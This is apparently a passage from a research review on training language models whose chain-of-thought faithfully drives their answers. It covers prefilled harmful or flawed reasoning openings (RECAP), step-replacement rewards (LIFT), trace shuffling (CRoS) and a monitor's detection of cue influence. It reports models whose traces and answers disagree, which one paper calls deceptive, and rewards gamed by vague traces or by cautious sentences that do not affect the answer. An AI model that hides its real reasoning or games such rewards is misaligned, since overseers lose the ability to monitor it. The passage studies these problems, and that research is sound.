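The planted openings had to be flawed. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead, the model ended up less safe than with no planted text, presumably because it could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning. Planting flawed openings in three quarters of the safety prompts worked better than planting them in every one, perhaps because the model otherwise got no practice at starting its own reasoning safely.

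### Recovery in mathematics

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tried the same idea on Qwen3-4B, planting one mathematical error at the start of some solutions. The model trained this way solved 24% of problems with a planted error, compared with 19% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20% before training. Both trained models solved 41% of problems without a planted error. With 100 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

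Methods based on imitation have had mixed success. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on inserted errors did not teach models to correct themselves, and cites earlier evidence that models self-correct poorly when the errors in training differ from their own. Two later methods use errors closer to the model's own. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) turns failed reasoning attempts into examples of recovery, and *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to prefer a corrected step over the step that would have followed an unnoticed error.

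### Revising the trace or ignoring it

When a model gives a safe answer after a harmful opening, it may have reconsidered its reasoning, or the reasoning may no longer have affected the answer. RECAP produced both kinds of cases.

On jailbreaks without planted text, the RECAP model reflected on its reasoning in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training. When its reasoning opened with planted text, the model first reflected in the first quarter of its own reasoning in 31% of cases and in the last quarter in 12%. The model therefore wasn't just reacting to the point where the planted text stopped.

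In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire trace with harmful reasoning and made the model answer immediately. The two RECAP models still gave safe answers 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. They could not revise the trace, so they must have rejected it in the answer. A developer would want this from a model under attack, but it also means that the trace had almost no influence on whether the answer was safe.

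One of the printed examples falls somewhere in between. The user asks how to kill a Python process, and the trace opens with a decision to refuse. The RECAP model goes on to "offer alternative solutions", which are the ordinary ways of ending a process. It gives a helpful answer without writing that the refusal was a mistake.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, propose a measure that helps to tell these cases apart. They classify the trace and the answer separately as safe or unsafe and count how often they disagree. A trace counts as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harm and turns away from it, or if the whole trace is harmless. When a model reasons harmfully but answers safely, the measure therefore counts a disagreement only if the trace doesn't show the change of course.

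On the same 313 requests, planted openings raised the disagreement rate from 2.6% to 33.2% in an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and from 5.8% to 37.4% in Gemma4-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose only from 0% to 1.6%. Zhou and colleagues call such disagreement "deceptive", a strong word for dropping a harmful plan without saying so.

Their own training method, SARA, keeps RECAP's flawed openings but rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. They report far fewer disagreements and no loss of helpfulness. Some of that improvement is expected, because the same judge helps set the reward and measure the result. The reward could also teach a model to write a cautious sentence that passes the test but has no effect on its answer.

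### Rewarding dependence on each step

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train in the opposite direction. They replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain, reworded to match the style of the original, and let the model write the rest again. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $r$ the original trace and $r^{(i)}$ the trace with step $i$ replaced and the rest rewritten, the step's score is

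$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$.

A score of 1 means the original answer became about 2.7 times less likely. LIFT trains on the altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8, with more weight on higher scores. It gives no weight to the replaced step or anything before it, so the model learns to continue after a strange step without learning to write one. A separate weight rewards the correct answer, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

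Swaroop and colleagues discarded traces that scored below 0.5 because in those the model had typically ignored the planted step or corrected itself. RECAP rewards this kind of correction. They also sampled the Qwen models' continuations at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so that the models would stray more and recover less.

As a check, they used a truncation measure that plants no foreign text. It is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when step $i$ and everything after it disappear:

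$s_i^{\mathrm{trunc}} = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$

In the notebooks example, the model gave the original answer a probability of 98% with the full trace, 60% with the first half and 15% with no trace. Removing the second half therefore scores $\ln(0.98/0.60) = 0.49$, and removing everything scores 1.88. This measure detects a loss of confidence even when the most likely answer stays the same, unlike early answering as Lanham and colleagues used it.

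The baseline in the table is the same model trained only on final answers:

| Model and test | Replaced step, baseline | Replaced step, LIFT | Truncation, baseline | Truncation, LIFT | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, school maths | 1.16 | 1.71 | 3.95 | 5.32 | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 0.58 | 1.33 | 3.47 | 4.66 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 0.59 | 1.12 | 2.54 | 3.87 | 90% | 90% |
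| Mistral-7B, yes-or-no questions | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, yes-or-no questions | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, yes-or-no questions | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 87% | 86% |

Truncation scores rose in every case, although LIFT doesn't train on them. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's nine-point drop in school maths is hard to attribute to chance with 480 questions.

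The accuracy that LIFT preserves depends on its weight for correct answers. Without that weight, Qwen3-8B's score for replaced steps in school maths rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%. Oddly, for the higher-scoring traces, the algorithm appends the correct answer to reasoning that planted irrelevant material has misdirected. This part of the training therefore seems to teach the model to answer correctly despite its trace, which is closer to RECAP's aim than to LIFT's.

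One of LIFT's own examples suggests that greater dependence on the trace can be undesirable. The question is whether playing happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral would be unusual. Before training, replacing any step of Qwen3-4B's reasoning had no effect on its answer. After training, doing so made the correct answer about 20 times less likely. The trained model relies more on its trace, but this question doesn't require one, and an irrelevant fact in the trace shouldn't cast doubt on the answer.

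### Other ways to raise the score

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reliably make models depend on their reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks and cut its traces at many points. On 19 of the tasks, the cuts affected the answer less after training than before. Where the traces ended up both unimportant and uninformative, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. Adding a reward for sensitivity to cuts reversed the decline without lowering accuracy.

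The same reward had bad side effects in another experiment. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, trained Gemma-3-4B with several rewards based on edited traces. With the reward for sensitivity to cuts, the traces shrank to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only correct answers earned a reward. Just 30% of the shorter traces explicitly derived the answer. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was 34.2%, below the untrained model's 37.0%. A vague trace can score well on this reward because it leaves the model partly guessing, and cutting the trace easily changes a guess.

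Rewarding sensitivity to planted mistakes did a different kind of damage, since a model that never checks its work is very sensitive to mistakes. Self-correction, which the researchers detected from words like "wait", fell from 18% of traces to 12%. On an arithmetic puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

Their alternative, CRoS, leaves the content of each step alone and shuffles the order. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, the score is

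$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$

where $s$ is the original trace and the $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$ are $M$ shuffled versions. This needn't punish self-correction, since shuffling can put an error after its correction and so make the order matter more. Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose to 46.8%, and 74% of the puzzle steps still tried out a calculation. But a frozen copy of the untrained model calculates the score, so the reward measures how much the order matters to that copy. The trained model may read the same trace differently.

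CRoS also made the model easier to mislead. The model's score for going along with hints rose from 0.106 before training to 0.218 after, although it also acknowledged a hint's influence in more of the relevant traces (34.0%, up from 20.2%). It declined fewer of the questions it should have left unanswered. Yu, Chen and colleagues think this may be an inherent consequence of relying more heavily on the trace.

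Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, had more success by cutting traces short. They penalise a model for being confident early in the trace and reward confidence that builds gradually. On hard arithmetic puzzles, accuracy rose by 42 percentage points and flawed reasoning fell by 48. A vague trace would score badly, because the reward also requires the model to become confident by the end.

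### Can a model do both?

A model can't both follow its reasoning and overrule it if following means that every change to the trace should change the answer. Under a looser definition, the two are compatible. A careful person who finds an error in their notes corrects it and works from the corrected version, so they still rely on the notes while rejecting part of them. A model that did the same would resist a planted error, but its answer would depend on the correction it wrote.

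An experimenter could test this directly by planting an error, waiting for the model to correct it, then changing the correction and asking for the answer. If the answer follows the changed correction, the revision influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have had it from the start. The test needs a problem that the model can't solve without a reasoning trace. Safety and maths differ here, because a model can usually recognise a harmful request from the request alone and loses little by disregarding its reasoning, whereas on a long calculation it would lose the answer.

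The older tests are hard to interpret until someone runs tests like this on trained models. RECAP should lower scores on corruption tests, at least for harmful requests, whether the model revises its reasoning or ignores it. Truncation scores on those requests may fall too, since the request alone now seems to determine the answer. LIFT raises both scores, but the corruption score could rise either because the model uses its reasoning better or because it no longer checks it.

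Evaluating a model on a test that wasn't used in its training helps, though less than one might hope. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models on one trace-editing test at a time and scored them on the other tests. Those scores improved in 96 of 144 comparisons. Gains carried over more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons, when the training used a test that removes knowledge from the model itself instead of editing the trace.

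Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it lets another model predict how the answer would change when the question changes. This reward doesn't depend on editing the trace, and it gives a model no reason to follow planted errors. Their training still involves edits, because having a language model rewrite unfaithful traces was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The method improved a monitor's accuracy at detecting the influence of misleading cues by 35 percentage points, but the improvement didn't extend to cues that argue against an answer.
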